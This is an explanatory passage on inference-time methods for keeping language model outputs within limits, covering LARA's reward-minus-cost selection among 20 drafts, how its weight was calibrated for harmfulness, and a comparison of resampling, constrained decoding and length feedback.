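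A learned penalty can also guide the choice between finished drafts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from July 2026, introduces LARA, which leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. In its main version, the model writes 20 answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. If λ were 0.2, the earlier summary A (reward 0.40, cost 0.3) would score 0.34 and summary B (reward 0.35, cost 0) would score 0.35, so the system would return B.

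To find the weight λ, the researchers collected 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and searched for the value that brought the average cost down to a threshold. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and chose a weight near the top of the resulting range as a precaution. The table shows how the weight changed with the threshold for Llama 3.2 3B, where the cost measures harmfulness.

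| Threshold | Weight λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none found | not feasible |

No weight could meet the strictest threshold, because the system can only choose among answers that the model already writes.

The theory behind LARA limits the average cost, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. It also describes an ideal policy that reweights every possible answer, and picking the best of 20 only approximates that policy. The measured average costs still met every feasible threshold. When a system applies the same score token by token, the weight is only a heuristic, because the cost of an unfinished answer is uncertain. According to a separate reward model, all three token-level versions gave less helpful answers than the unguided model.

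Choosing among 20 answers worked best among the methods that don't train the language model, but Safe RLHF, which does train it, achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o mini, used as a second judge, gave similar ratings across weights when the system chose among 20 answers. The researchers attribute this to its tendency to rate helpfulness and harmlessness together. That is plausible, but the evidence that the calibrated weight helps then comes mainly from learned reward and cost models.

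LARA is unnecessary for a strict word limit, because the system can discard every draft that is too long and return the best remaining one. A weight is more useful when a summary may run slightly over the limit if it is much better.

### Guarantees, expense and quality compared

| Method | Guarantee | Expense | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and resample | Every returned output passes the check, but some requests may get no output | One full draft per attempt | Keeps the model's own preferences among compliant texts |
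| Constrained decoding | Exact for length, wording and format if a valid text fits | About 10% more time, or 3 to 10 times as much with a hidden Markov model | Can force unnatural text, less so with probability guidance |
| Length feedback | None | A pause after each sentence | Usually a small loss, occasionally a large one |
| LARA | At best, a limit on average cost | 20 drafts per answer, plus calibration | Too high a weight makes answers less helpful |

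A system can combine these methods. To keep a summary to at most 50 words, for example, it could use feedback to help the model finish naturally, check the word count, resample if the summary is too long, and use a mask only if several drafts fail.

Training still matters because it determines how many drafts the system needs. When DistilGPT2 is asked for the least copying on Newsroom-b, constrained training would cut the average number of drafts per compliant summary from about 270 to 1.1, if the compliance rate were the same for every article. On CNN/DailyMail, the trained model would still need about 52.
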